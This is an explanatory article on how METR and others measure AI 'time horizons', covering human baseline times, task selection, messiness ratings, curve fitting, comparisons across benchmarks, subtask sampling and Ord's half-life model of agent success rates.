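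METR's method treats every human time as a single known number, whether it comes from several people or from a guess. An earlier reanalysis of METR's data, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, also treated the times as exact because the raw timing data weren't all available. It said that this made its margins of error too narrow. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler estimated how uncertain each time was, accounting for failed attempts, small numbers of attempts and tasks that nobody had completed, and carried that uncertainty through to the horizons and the doubling time.

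The confidence intervals for the horizons widened by only 14%. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, which makes sense because someone who fails after six hours has shown that the task can take longer. The largest shift in horizons, a factor of 2.3, came from assuming a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people, but even then the doubling time barely changed. Kwa had likewise found that random errors in the human times made little difference.

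This is good evidence that the trend doesn't depend on how METR handles failures or on the small number of attempts per task. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had stronger baseliners on the harder tasks, a bias that could change the doubling time. If the people timed on eight-hour tasks work twice as fast as those timed on one-hour tasks, an average baseliner would need 16 hours for the longer tasks, as in the case above where the true doubling time was three months instead of four. A similar bias could arise even if METR assigned people at random, since weaker baseliners are more likely to fail and drop out of the average. Either way, models would be improving faster than the trend line suggests.

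ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this. The answer would matter most for tasks of up to eight hours. METR has few measured times for longer tasks, so what kind of person the experts had in mind when they estimated task lengths matters more there.

### How METR chooses its tasks

METR also selects tasks differently depending on their length. For SWAA, it wrote 71 questions without running any model on them, then dropped five because more than one baseliner had got them wrong. Its choice of longer tasks depends much more on the abilities of current models, since it mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), the original tasks mostly took contractors eight hours or less and the best models could already complete many of them, so METR was building longer ones.

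METR's aims for HCAST provide some protection against the selection bias this could cause. METR wanted realistic work that somebody with a few years of experience in the field could do, and didn't try to make the tasks as hard as possible for people or for models. It also checked that at least one person could complete each task from the instructions alone, which rules out impossible tasks.

The January 2026 revision was less systematic. METR added 73 HCAST tasks that were not in the original paper but later passed its quality checks. It also removed 15 tasks and altered 53, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring was faulty or a model could easily get a good score without doing the work. METR acknowledges that it had no rigid selection criteria and that the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones.

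METR's reasons for keeping the suite small are mostly practical. One of the paper's authors told the contributor that the team had made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable margins of error, and had already spent more than $150,000 on baselining. According to a comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a LessWrong post about the benchmark, the incomplete HCAST and RE-Bench timings took several researcher-years. In the note for METR, Kwa defended choosing quality over quantity, but added that the shortage of tasks longer than two hours was becoming a problem. A small suite was a reasonable way to find out whether horizons double every seven months or every two years, but it is much less suitable for detecting a change of pace within a single year.

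More money wouldn't remove every difficulty. According to the same LessWrong comment, most tasks that take people 16 hours or more are not fully self-contained, so a suite that accepts only self-contained tasks will become less typical of real work as its tasks get longer. Cotra pointed out that an hour of debugging is nearly impossible to divide among several people, while a month-long software project often goes faster if a team splits it up. A very long task may therefore be easier than its length suggests if a model can divide it well and keep good records.

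METR's latest update, by Kinniment and colleagues, adds tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one exercise, models had to design new AI evaluations. People rather than a program scored the results, and METR's researchers didn't consider any of the evaluations useful.

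## How well human time predicts failure once other characteristics are counted

Most of METR's results still come from automatically scored tasks, since it has only begun to use open-ended work that people have to score. Researchers can rate the automatically scored tasks on characteristics other than length and check whether the ratings help predict failure. Length doesn't fully predict failure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports an average correlation of 0.71 between two models' success rates across tasks. The correlation is still 0.38 after adjusting for each task's length, so models tend to fail the same tasks for reasons that length doesn't capture.

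### Rating tasks for messiness

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 messy features of real work that they expected to make tasks harder for models. Two contractors and a researcher marked each feature as present or absent in the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and the number present is the task's messiness score. A task gets a point, for example, if its environment changes while the model is working, if an early mistake could permanently lower the score, or if the model has no easy way to check its answer before submitting it. A task also gets a point if it involves a limited resource. For example, in two of the tasks that were hardest for models relative to task length, the model has to guess a hidden function and is penalized for every test it runs.

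The researchers then compared each task's actual success rate with the rate its length would predict. Each extra point of messiness lowered success by about 8.1 percentage points, and messiness explained about 25% of the variation that length did not. On these figures, a task with a messiness score of 6 would have a success rate about 32 points lower than an equally long task with a score of 2. This effect is large, and because messier tasks also tend to be longer, messiness confounds the relationship between task length and success.

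This method may understate the effect of messiness. Most of the messy tasks are long, so the success curve already includes part of that effect, and the researchers subtracted the curve before they looked at messiness. In a simple linear version of the analysis, if length and messiness had a correlation of 0.6, the method would find only 64% of the true effect (1 − 0.6²). The choice of features could make the effect look larger. Kwa and colleagues chose the features partly because they expected the models of the time to do worse on tasks that had them, and they warn that the ratings may work less well for models released much earlier or later.

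To examine the trend over time, the researchers divided the tasks into a messier group and a cleaner one. On tasks of less than an hour, average success rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. They found neither slower progress nor a plateau on the messier tasks. Messiness seems to have lowered success rates but made little difference to how fast they improved.

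But even the messier tasks were quite clean. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Similar progress on tasks that score 2 and 5 is weak evidence about progress on tasks that score 12. They largely accept this point, writing that their experiments don't rule out a much slower trend on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job, and that accurate forecasts will require more realistic benchmarks.

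People may also misjudge what makes a task messy for a model. METR took a task that involves finding a fact in a collection of research papers, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and removed a hint about where to look. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The hint had mentioned the "AR report". With it, o1 often searched for that exact phrase, found nothing because the report was called the "ARA report", and guessed. Without it, o1 searched more widely. This was a single task, but it shows that a change can make a task longer and messier for people but easier for a model.

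### Where adjustment stops working

A regression can adjust only for characteristics that somebody has rated. The 16 messiness features don't include the need for rare knowledge, for example, so whatever difficulty that need adds to longer tasks still counts as an effect of length.

The characteristic also has to vary among tasks of the same length. Suppose every one-hour task had a messiness score of 2, every eight-hour task had a score of 5, and success fell from 60% to 20% between them. Either the three doublings of length or the three extra points of messiness could explain the whole drop. Hundreds more tasks of the same two kinds wouldn't separate the two effects, but a few clean eight-hour tasks or messy one-hour tasks would help a great deal.

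Very few of METR's short tasks have high messiness scores. The regression assumes that a point of messiness has the same effect at every task length, but testing this for short tasks would require more short tasks with high scores. No task in the suite involves working with other people or agents, so the results provide no evidence about the effect of collaboration at any length.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

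Fithian and Nguyen took an approach that doesn't need ratings. They estimated each task's AI difficulty from the results alone and examined how it varies with human time. Their data covered 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and the fuller of their two statistical models has this form:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_j - \beta\theta_i)}}, \qquad \theta_i = f(\log_2 t_i) + \text{family effect} + \text{residual}$$

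Here *α* is the ability of AI model *j*, *θ* is the difficulty of task *i*, and *β* is a steepness that all the AI models share. The function *f* converts human time into difficulty. It is a spline, a smooth curve made by joining simpler curves, and it can only rise or stay flat as tasks get longer. METR's usual method amounts to requiring *f* to be a straight line.

The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that succeeds on half of the 3-minute tasks therefore needs only a little more ability to succeed on half of the 30-minute tasks. Going from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger gain in ability because difficulty rises throughout that range, although both increases are tenfold and appear the same size on METR's plot.

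The flat stretch might explain some of the fast progress in 2024. In Kwa and colleagues' data, horizons rose from about 6 minutes for Claude 3 Opus to 39 minutes for o1, and most of that rise was within the flat stretch. It can't fully explain the recent speed-up, because horizons kept rising quickly in 2025, when the best models were already beyond 30 minutes.

A flexible curve nearly always fits existing data better than a straight line, so Fithian and Nguyen tested theirs by cross-validation. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curve to four of them, predicted the results for the fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every group. Keeping each family in a single group prevented them from testing the curve on near-copies of tasks it had been fitted to. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, combining four scoring rules with three ways of weighting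 the tasks. Both of their models did better than the straight line on all 12.

Much of the improvement came from six AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most AI models, the margin of error was too wide to show a difference. The straight and curved versions are nearly the same for the strongest models. METR had tried splines before without success, which Fithian and Nguyen attribute to METR fitting a separate curve to each AI model.

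They also found that task length leaves a lot unexplained even where the curve is steep. If a model's chance of success depended only on task length, and repeated attempts were independent, a model's attempts at a given task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. The actual figure is 83%, so GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many tasks near its horizon fit a general pattern.

A confound could explain the flat stretch. If the 2-minute tasks in the suite are unusually hard in some respect other than length, or the 30-minute tasks unusually easy, that difference could cancel the effect of length.

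But task length in this range may matter little to models. A model that can write a 20-line program might find a 100-line program about as easy, even though a person would need much longer to type and check it. Errors in the human times could also flatten the curve, since reading the instructions takes up much of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes. The curve would look the same under all of these explanations. Fithian and Nguyen similarly point out that if difficulty varies widely where the curve is flat, either difficulty is hard to predict or analysts have yet to find the right predictor. Their model doesn't include ratings of messiness or any other characteristic, so it can't show what that predictor would be.

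The bend has little effect on METR's plot. Fithian and Nguyen plotted rescaled ability estimates in place of the horizons, and the result was almost identical to METR's published points (*R*² = 0.996). They suggest that METR's straight-line method may be measuring ability on the suite as a whole. If so, the steady rise in the plot reflects real progress on these tasks, but converting a point on it into minutes or hours of human work is less reliable.

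### How much the method matters

Fithian and Nguyen tried to improve on a version of METR's method that came from Alexander Barry, who tested 11 alternatives to the usual success curve in a March 2026 note for METR. Some of them allow for occasional failures on very easy tasks, and others don't assume a fixed shape. For each combination of AI model and task family, Barry fitted each curve without that model's attempts at that family and then predicted the results of those attempts. A curve with the same steepness for every model predicted best on both measures of error, though several others, including METR's usual curve, did about as well. The usual curve lets steepness vary by model, which apparently adds more noise than information.

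Several choices nevertheless have a sizeable effect on the horizons of recent models:

| Change to METR's method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Another reasonable success curve | Up to 35% shorter | Up to 100% longer |
| Correction for noise in human times | About 30% shorter (possibly 0 to 60%) | About 20% longer (possibly 0 to 50%) |
| Human times capped at 8 hours | 10% to 15% shorter | Little change |
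| Private tasks only | 40% shorter for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for other models | Shorter for many recent models |

Estimates of how long tasks take humans are quite noisy. Barry estimated that 80% of single attempts by baseliners are within a factor of about three of a task's true human time, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Random errors also tend to make the longest listed times too long and the shortest too short, which inflates the horizons of models that can do the longest tasks.

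To estimate how much noise in the times affected the horizons, Barry added more noise, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This correction lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes. With the shared-steepness curve, whose estimate was already lower, the correction was only 6%. Barry warns against relying on these exact figures, because adding a similar amount of noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

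The horizons of models older than Claude Opus 4.5 hardly changed, so the correction would mainly affect the recent trend. A fall from 12 hours to 7 hours 40 minutes is about 0.65 doublings. If horizons had seemed to double three times in a year, but the last model's horizon was overestimated by that much, the doubling time would be about five months instead of four.

Random errors in the human times also affect the success curve, making length look like a weaker predictor of failure than it is. Part of the variation that length seems to leave unexplained therefore comes from these errors.

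The last row of the table is an example of how strength on a few long tasks of a particular kind can add hours to a model's horizon. About 15% of the suite's tasks are public, and without them Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Four RE-Bench problems account for nearly all of its gains over Claude Opus 4.5 on public tasks. Opus 4.5 succeeded in at most half of its attempts at each problem, and Opus 4.6 in at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Barry noted that Opus 4.6 is especially good at optimization, where the aim is to get the best possible score.

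Barry considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any choice of curve, often a factor of two in either direction. METR's confidence intervals account for that uncertainty only by resampling the tasks METR already has, so they don't cover the possibility that other kinds of tasks would give a different answer.

### Comparing whole task sets

Researchers need other benchmarks to study other kinds of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), by Kwa and Vincent Cheng, applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. Two later studies cover work less like the tasks in METR's suite. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, tests whether models can operate a computer through its screen on long everyday and professional jobs. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues asked experienced workers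 to judge models' answers to tasks from their own occupations.

The figures below are mostly from 2025, so they are useful for comparing kinds of task but don't describe today's best models.

| Task set | 50% horizon | Doubling time | How length relates to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software and research tasks | About 100 minutes | About 4 months | Odds of failure rise about 1.8 times per doubling of length |
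| Science questions, math contests, programming puzzles | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months | Very strongly for programming puzzles, weakly for the best models on science questions |
| SWE-bench Verified | 51 minutes (o1) | About 70 days | Uncertain, because the times for easy tasks are far too short |
| Computer use (OSWorld, WebArena) | 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning | Similar to software | Assumed to be the same as in METR's suite |
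| SWE-Lancer | None calculated | None calculated | No significant link between a job's price and failure |
| Video questions | None calculated | None calculated | Weakly or not at all |
| OSWorld 2.0 | None, since success is below 50% at every length | None | Success falls from 24% to zero for GPT-5.5 |
| Workers' tasks | About 2,000 hours, by extrapolation | 2.7 months | Odds of failure rise about 1.08 times per doubling |

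METR concluded that its suite was not an outlier. This is encouraging for the calendar trend because the benchmarks come from different authors and cover different subjects. But progress wasn't equally fast everywhere. The doubling time was about 20 months for Tesla's driver-assistance system, where METR counted an hour without the driver taking over as success on an hour-long task.

Many of the human times in that study are rough estimates. For the programming puzzles in LiveCodeBench, Kwa used a personal rule of thumb that an easy puzzle takes 8 minutes, a medium one 20 and a hard one 40. Models' success rates fell very steeply from the easy puzzles to the hard ones. If length had the same effect here as in METR's suite, the hard puzzles would need to take about 40 times as long as the easy ones to explain this drop, which is implausible. METR suspects that the hard puzzles are also harder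 in ways other than length. Length predicts failure especially well on this benchmark, but it is probably strongly confounded with these other sources of difficulty.

Length can also stop predicting failure as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, longer questions were clearly harder for GPT-4 Turbo but only slightly harder for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The range of question lengths is narrow and the sample is small, but a time horizon for Gemini 2.5 Pro on these questions wouldn't mean much.

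The short doubling time on SWE-bench Verified could be due entirely to errors in the assumed human times. Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, the horizon rose from 6.4 to 39 minutes (2.6 doublings) on METR's suite and from 50 seconds to 51 minutes (nearly six doublings) on SWE-bench Verified. Kwa and colleagues had assigned 3.9 minutes to each SWE-bench Verified task in the easiest group, but contractors averaged 33 minutes on the four they tried. On two tasks in the one-to-four-hour group, contractors averaged 132 minutes, close to the assumed 120. The measured times for these two groups are only two doublings apart, rather than the almost five assumed. An error of that size would be enough to explain the difference in doubling times, although six tasks are too few to be sure.

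METR did not calculate a horizon for benchmarks where, for more than half of the models, doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. This rule excluded video questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos of under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes, so its success rate would drop below half only for videos of more than 1,000 minutes. Video length is a poor stand-in for human time, since a viewer can skip to the relevant part, so METR also ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions with labels for the relevant segments. The length of those segments made little or no difference. One plausible reason is that a question about a long video doesn't necessarily take more steps to answer.

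METR couldn't run the same check on OSWorld and WebArena because it had only overall scores for them. It calculated their horizons by assuming that task length had the same effect as in its own suite. The horizons are useful as a rough comparison, but they are not evidence that longer computer-use tasks are harder.

### Long tasks on a computer screen

The 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take people a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the original OSWorld. One task is to submit an expense claim using receipts from an email account, charges from a bank's website and rules from a policy document. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, 19% of those between 45 and 90 minutes, and 17% of those between 90 and 137 minutes. It completed 5% of those between 137 and 163 minutes, and none of the longer ones. Claude Opus 4.7 showed almost the same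 pattern. Each group has only 17 to 25 tasks, so one task changes a group's score by four to six percentage points.

Strict scoring could explain some of the fall in success on longer tasks. A model passes a task only if it satisfies every checkpoint, and tasks have 27 checkpoints on average. If a model had a 98% chance of satisfying each one independently, it would pass 58% of tasks with 27 checkpoints but only 34% of tasks with 54. So if longer tasks have more checkpoints, success would fall with length even if the model were as likely to satisfy each checkpoint in a long task as in a short one.

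Short tasks were also often hard for models. *OSWORLD 2.0* classed a task as easy for people if it took them less than half an hour, and as easy or hard for models according to their average partial score. Only 11% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for models, and 44% were hard. In one task, an advertisement drifts across a booking page. A person closes it without thinking, but a model works from a screenshot, and the button has moved by the time the model clicks. *OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that time-horizon trends from software tasks apply only partly to general computer use.

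### Why length matters so little for workers' tasks

The study by Mertens and colleagues is the most serious challenge to the idea that length predicts failure in general. They started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, and kept those on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model would save at least 10% of the time. They then wrote more than 12,000 specific examples of these tasks and collected answers from 41 models. People with experience of the work rated each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager would accept it without edits. They also estimated how long each task would take a person, usually one to ten hours.

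On the workers' tasks, models succeeded 60% of the time overall, and a tenfold increase in task length lowered success by only about 6.6 percentage points. That is a fall of 0.27 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of success), compared with 1.08 in the same regression on METR's data. The gap is larger within single models, because the average fall for a single model in METR's data is about 2.0. Pooling weak and strong models presumably flattened METR's curve. It made little difference on the workers' tasks, where most single models have curves about as flat as the combined one.

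The doubling time of 2.7 months is short mostly because this slope is so flat. Success on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to 70% in 15 months, a gain of 0.44 in log-odds. Doubling task length lowers the log-odds by only 0.08, so the gain offsets more than five doublings, or one every 2.8 months. If each doubling lowered the log-odds by 0.33, as in the same regression on METR's data, the same gain would offset 1.4 doublings, or one every 11 months.

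The fitted slope gives implausibly long horizons. A model that fails 30% of 90-minute tasks would have a 50% horizon of about 2,000 hours, or a full year's work. METR's rule would have excluded these data, and Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

They considered several explanations for the flat slope. The lack of very short tasks doesn't seem to be the cause, because removing the shortest tasks from METR's data only reduced the slope there from 1.08 to 0.99. Subject matter isn't enough to explain it either, since computer and mathematical occupations had a slope of 0.29, close to the average. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the curve, but the median error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole gap. Barry's figures imply a median error of a factor of about two for the experts who estimate METR's task lengths.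 The workers may be less accurate than those experts, but probably not by that much.

The form of the tasks is a better candidate. Mertens and colleagues put everything a model needed into the prompt and asked for an answer of no more than 700 words, so a task that takes a person a week didn't require the model to do a week's worth of separate steps. Their raters judged the finished text, while METR uses programs to check whether the result works. The GPT-4 filter may also have removed some of the long tasks that models are worst at, which would make length look less important. These differences occur together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. One way to start separating them would be to have workers rate written answers to METR's own tasks.

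## Building easier tasks by sampling subtasks of harder ones

Short and long tasks that come from different projects can differ in many ways besides length. Subtask sampling reduces this problem by using parts of the long tasks as the short ones, which keeps the subject, tools and scoring style as similar as possible.

Rein described something like this as METR's aim in an interview with the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, which appears in The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*. Rein said that nobody can vary how long tasks take humans without varying anything else, so METR tried to make its easiest tasks "essentially sub-parts of the harder tasks", such as a single command that a programmer would need in the middle of a software project. Rein admitted that METR couldn't do this perfectly, and worried that the team might have unintentionally simplified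 some tasks by about the amount needed to produce a straight trend line.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* similarly describes the SWAA questions as short segments of software developers' work. But METR wrote them separately rather than taking them from the HCAST and RE-Bench projects. One question offers a choice of four files that might contain a password, a list that a developer wouldn't be given during a real project. SWAA therefore only loosely follows the idea of sampling subtasks, and nobody seems to have published a time-horizon trend based on subtasks taken directly from harder tasks.

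### The procedure

A strict version would have five steps:

1. Choose long projects that skilled people have already completed, and keep a record of their work.
2. Mark checkpoints in the record where a definite piece of work is finished and a program or a person can verify it. Save the files, the running software and the worker's notes at each checkpoint.
3. Draw parts by a rule fixed in advance, such as a random draw. Evaluators who choose freely will tend to pick parts that are easy to describe and score, which makes the short tasks tidier than the projects they come from.
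4. Start the model from the correct state at the beginning of each part and tell it what to achieve by the end.
5. Time people on the same parts, with the same starting state and instructions. Other people and fresh runs of the model attempt the whole projects.

The technology for saving and restoring a half-finished project already exists. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that divides computer-use tasks into milestones, each with its own check. One task, for example, consists of updating a record, preparing a report and exporting it as a searchable PDF. When an attempt passes a check, the system saves the workspace together with the agent's notes on what it has done, what it has learned and what remains. Later attempts start from there. NorthCUA uses this system to produce training data, but an evaluator would need much the same one, including the notes, because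 a model that receives only the files has to work out why they look the way they do.

### Benchmarks that already score subtasks

Some benchmarks divide tasks into parts so that models can earn partial credit. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) has 40 professional-level cybersecurity challenges in which the player must find a secret string called a flag. It divides each challenge into a series of questions. For one challenge, the model has to identify the file that contains the account credentials, the file that contains the security flaw, the operator that causes the flaw, the type of value that exploits it and, finally, the flag.

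Models did much better on subtasks than on whole challenges. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 10% of the whole challenges but an average of 46.8% of the subtasks. This doesn't cleanly compare short tasks with long ones, though, because the model keeps its memory from one question to the next and later questions can give away earlier answers. In the example above, the third question names the file that answers the second. GPT-4o got the second question wrong and still answered the rest correctly, including the one about the flag. *Cybench* also has no human times for the subtasks. Its times are how long the first team took to solve each whole challenge, without the questions as a guide.

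*Cybench* gives some idea of how much a ready-made plan helps, because the last question always has the same goal as the whole challenge. With the earlier questions as a guide, Llama 3.1 405B found the flag in 15% of challenges instead of 7.5%, and GPT-4o in 17.5% instead of 12.5%. o1-preview's score did not change, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 17.5% to 15%. These are differences of one to three challenges out of 40. Guided models could also take more turns, with five per question compared with 15 for a whole challenge without guidance.

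Differences in budget can even make scores on whole tasks higher than scores on subtasks. *CT0* (2026), a report on a small cybersecurity model, includes earlier runs in which the best system solved 28 of 33 whole challenges (85%), with three attempts at each and up to 300 interactions per attempt. On the 171 subtasks of *Cybench*, with one attempt each and a small fixed budget, the strongest model scored 56.1%. *CT0* rightly treats the two scores as not comparable, and anyone using subtask sampling would have to avoid the same mismatch in budgets. One reasonable rule would be to make the model's budget for each task proportional to the time a human takes to do it.

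Other benchmarks check for milestones within a single continuous run. In *AndroidLens* (2025), a benchmark of phone tasks, GPT-4o uses the record of a run to decide when the agent reached each milestone. If the milestones have a fixed order, it doesn't look for the second until it has found the first. Only runs that reached the early milestones then provide evidence about later ones, so a late milestone may look easy because the weaker runs never got that far. Subtask sampling avoids this by giving every run a correct start.

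### What still changes when the project stays the same

Parts of one project share its subject, programming language and tools, and an evaluator can score them all in the same way. But they may require different knowledge. A cryptography project includes hours of ordinary programming, so a part drawn from it may need no cryptography.

Using only part of a project as a task also removes some of what makes the project hard, because someone else has already done the planning. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, a blog post that draws on its author's experience at METR, points out that getting the best score in an eight-hour machine-learning experiment requires deciding how to spend the remaining time and computing power. Models often persist with an approach that isn't working, but they can't make that mistake if the subtask begins after the original worker chose a good approach.

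A subtask also has a clearer goal than the full project, because the evaluator has to define what counts as finishing it. In the original project, the worker may have spent an hour working out what that step should be. The model also starts the subtask with correct files, so it never has to notice and repair its own error from three hours earlier.

These three changes all make a subtask easier than the same hour of work inside the project. Success rates would then fall more steeply from subtask to whole project than they would from length alone. The *z* used earlier for the trend line still rises with length, though probably by less than it does between unrelated tasks.

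Human times for subtasks can also be too long, because people who attempt part of a project have to learn about the project first, as METR's contractors had to with METR's own code. Suppose a newcomer needs an hour to understand a project before doing a part that took the original worker an hour. The part counts as a two-hour task. The whole project still counts as 16 hours if that figure includes the time spent learning about it, so the part and the whole are three doublings apart instead of four. If models needed 16 months to progress from the part to the whole, the doubling time would appear to be 5.3 months rather than four.

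The evaluator could instead use the original worker's time of one hour, but that worker had context on the project that the model lacks. It might be better to let people study the project before timing them, and to give the model the same material without counting it against its budget.

Evaluators can also restore some of the missing difficulty by starting the model from files it produced in an earlier run, leaving out the description of the next step, or both. Comparing the results with those from clean starts would show how much each change affects performance.

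### Drawing parts and drawing moments

An evaluator can sample a subtask at random by picking one of the project's parts, or by picking a moment of working time and taking the part it falls in. Suppose a 16-hour project consists of eight one-hour parts and one eight-hour stretch of debugging. The first method has a one in nine chance of picking the debugging, and the parts it picks average about 1.8 hours. The second has a one in two chance, and the average is 4.5 hours.

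Suppose the model succeeds 90% of the time on the one-hour parts but only 20% of the time on the debugging. Its average success rate is 82% if the evaluator picks parts at random, and 55% if the evaluator picks random moments in the project and tests the parts they fall in. The first figure is the average share of the project's steps the model can do. The second is closer to what an employer would want to know, since it weights each step by the hours it takes.

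This difference in weighting matters less for a time horizon, which separates tasks by length, but the position of the checkpoints still matters. Someone debugging for eight hours may not reach a verifiable result until the end. All the one-hour tasks from this project would then come from its tidier phases, and short tasks would again be cleaner than long ones. Evaluators could instead pick a random moment and use the next hour of work as the task. This would include the debugging, but they would have to invent a goal for an hour that had no natural end.

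### Sixteen parts and one project

Results on subtasks are most useful alongside results on the full tasks they come from. Suppose a 16-hour project has 16 one-hour parts, and a model has a 90% chance of solving each. If a single failure ruins the project and the failures are independent, the model's chance of completing the project is 0.9^16, or about 19%.

The average for the parts isn't enough to make that prediction, however. Suppose the model always solves every part of half the projects, and has an 80% chance on each part of the others. The average part still has a success rate of 90%. But the model completes all of the easier projects and 2.8% of the harder ones (0.8 to the power 16), for an average of 51%. Other ways of distributing the same failures give very different results:

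| How the failures are distributed | Average part | Whole project |
|---|---|---|
| Every part has a 90% chance | 90% | 19% |
| Each project has eight certain parts and eight at 80% | 90% | 17% |
| Each project has 15 parts at 96% and one impossible part | 90% | 0% |
| Half the projects are certain, half have all parts at 80% | 90% | 51% |
| The model solves every part of nine projects in ten, and no part of the tenth | 90% | 90% |

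Differences between projects raise the success rate on whole projects, while differences between the parts of a project lower it. An evaluator therefore has to record which project each part came from and draw many parts from each project. With two parts per project, the model solves both 81% of the time in the first row and 82% in the fourth. It would take about 6,000 projects for that gap to be twice the standard error. With eight parts per project, the model solves all eight 43% of the time in the first row and 58% in the fourth, and 100 projects would be enough.

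*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared such predictions with real results for the milestone method, which Mary Phuong and colleagues had introduced earlier that year to estimate small chances of success on dangerous tasks. If a model completes a task once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator needs about 1,000 runs to see one success. If the task has ten parts, each of which the model solves half the time, the evaluator can use far fewer runs by estimating the chance for each part and multiplying them. Each part starts either from a solution written by a person or from one of the model's successful runs.

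The test covered ten multi-step tasks, mostly from the GAIA benchmark, with 100 runs of each whole task and 100 of each part. Højmark and colleagues first counted a run of a whole task as a success only if the model submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order. The prediction was then within its margin of error for nine of the ten tasks. When they counted only the final answer, the prediction was too low for seven of the ten, because models could reach the right answer without passing every milestone in the expected order. The researchers had deliberately chosen tasks with a strict sequence, so the error could be larger for tasks such as debugging, which can be solved in many ways.

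If a model does better on whole projects than its results on the parts predict, it may have found another way to complete a project, fixed an early mistake later, or saved effort because it already knew the project from earlier parts. The projects may also differ in difficulty, as in the 51% example.

A model that does worse than predicted may be bad at planning, or its early work may have flaws that the checks missed. The steps may also become harder inside a longer task, which experiments that lengthen a single task can test. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead treats a shortfall as a sign that the model isn't making full use of its abilities. In one of the paper's tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. The researchers tested how well the model could estimate the height of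 one block, simulated the towers it would build if it used that ability fully, and compared them with the towers it actually built.

Several of these causes can offset each other. A model that plans badly but repairs its mistakes well could complete exactly the predicted 19% of the projects, so an accurate prediction doesn't prove that the failures are independent.

### Ord's half-life model

The best-known explanation of time horizons uses the same multiplication. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a model has a constant risk of failing in each minute of human time. Its chance of completing a task is then

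$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where *t* is again the human time and *h* the 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If a model has a 50% chance of doing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model in the first row of the table has a half-life of 6.6 hours.

Ord, a researcher at Oxford, suggested that the risk might be constant because a long task may be a chain of subtasks in which failing any one means failing the whole task. A 60-minute task would then be as hard as six 10-minute tasks in a row. This would also suggest that models are poor at recovering from mistakes. The formula has one adjustable number per model, whereas METR's usual curve has two, and Ord judged that it fitted METR's results about as well. It implies that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times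 the 50% horizon, which gives 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes.

People didn't fit the pattern. Their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate at 12 hours was above 20%. Ord thought that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the graph might combine people of different ability.

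In February 2026 Ord changed his mind about AI models too. A new analysis of METR's data had added a second number, *k*, to the formula:

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

If *k* is 1, this is the half-life model. If *k* is below 1, the risk of failure declines as the task goes on. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reported that *k* was below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Because a formula with an extra number always fits better, what persuaded him was that every model differed from 1 in the same direction. These values give quite different chances away from the 50% horizon:

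| Length of task | Constant risk (*k* = 1) | AI models (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

METR's usual curve fits slightly better than this formula, but the two are hard to tell apart except at the extremes. The 99% horizon is about 20 times shorter under this formula, and Ord concluded that horizons at that level of reliability are very uncertain.

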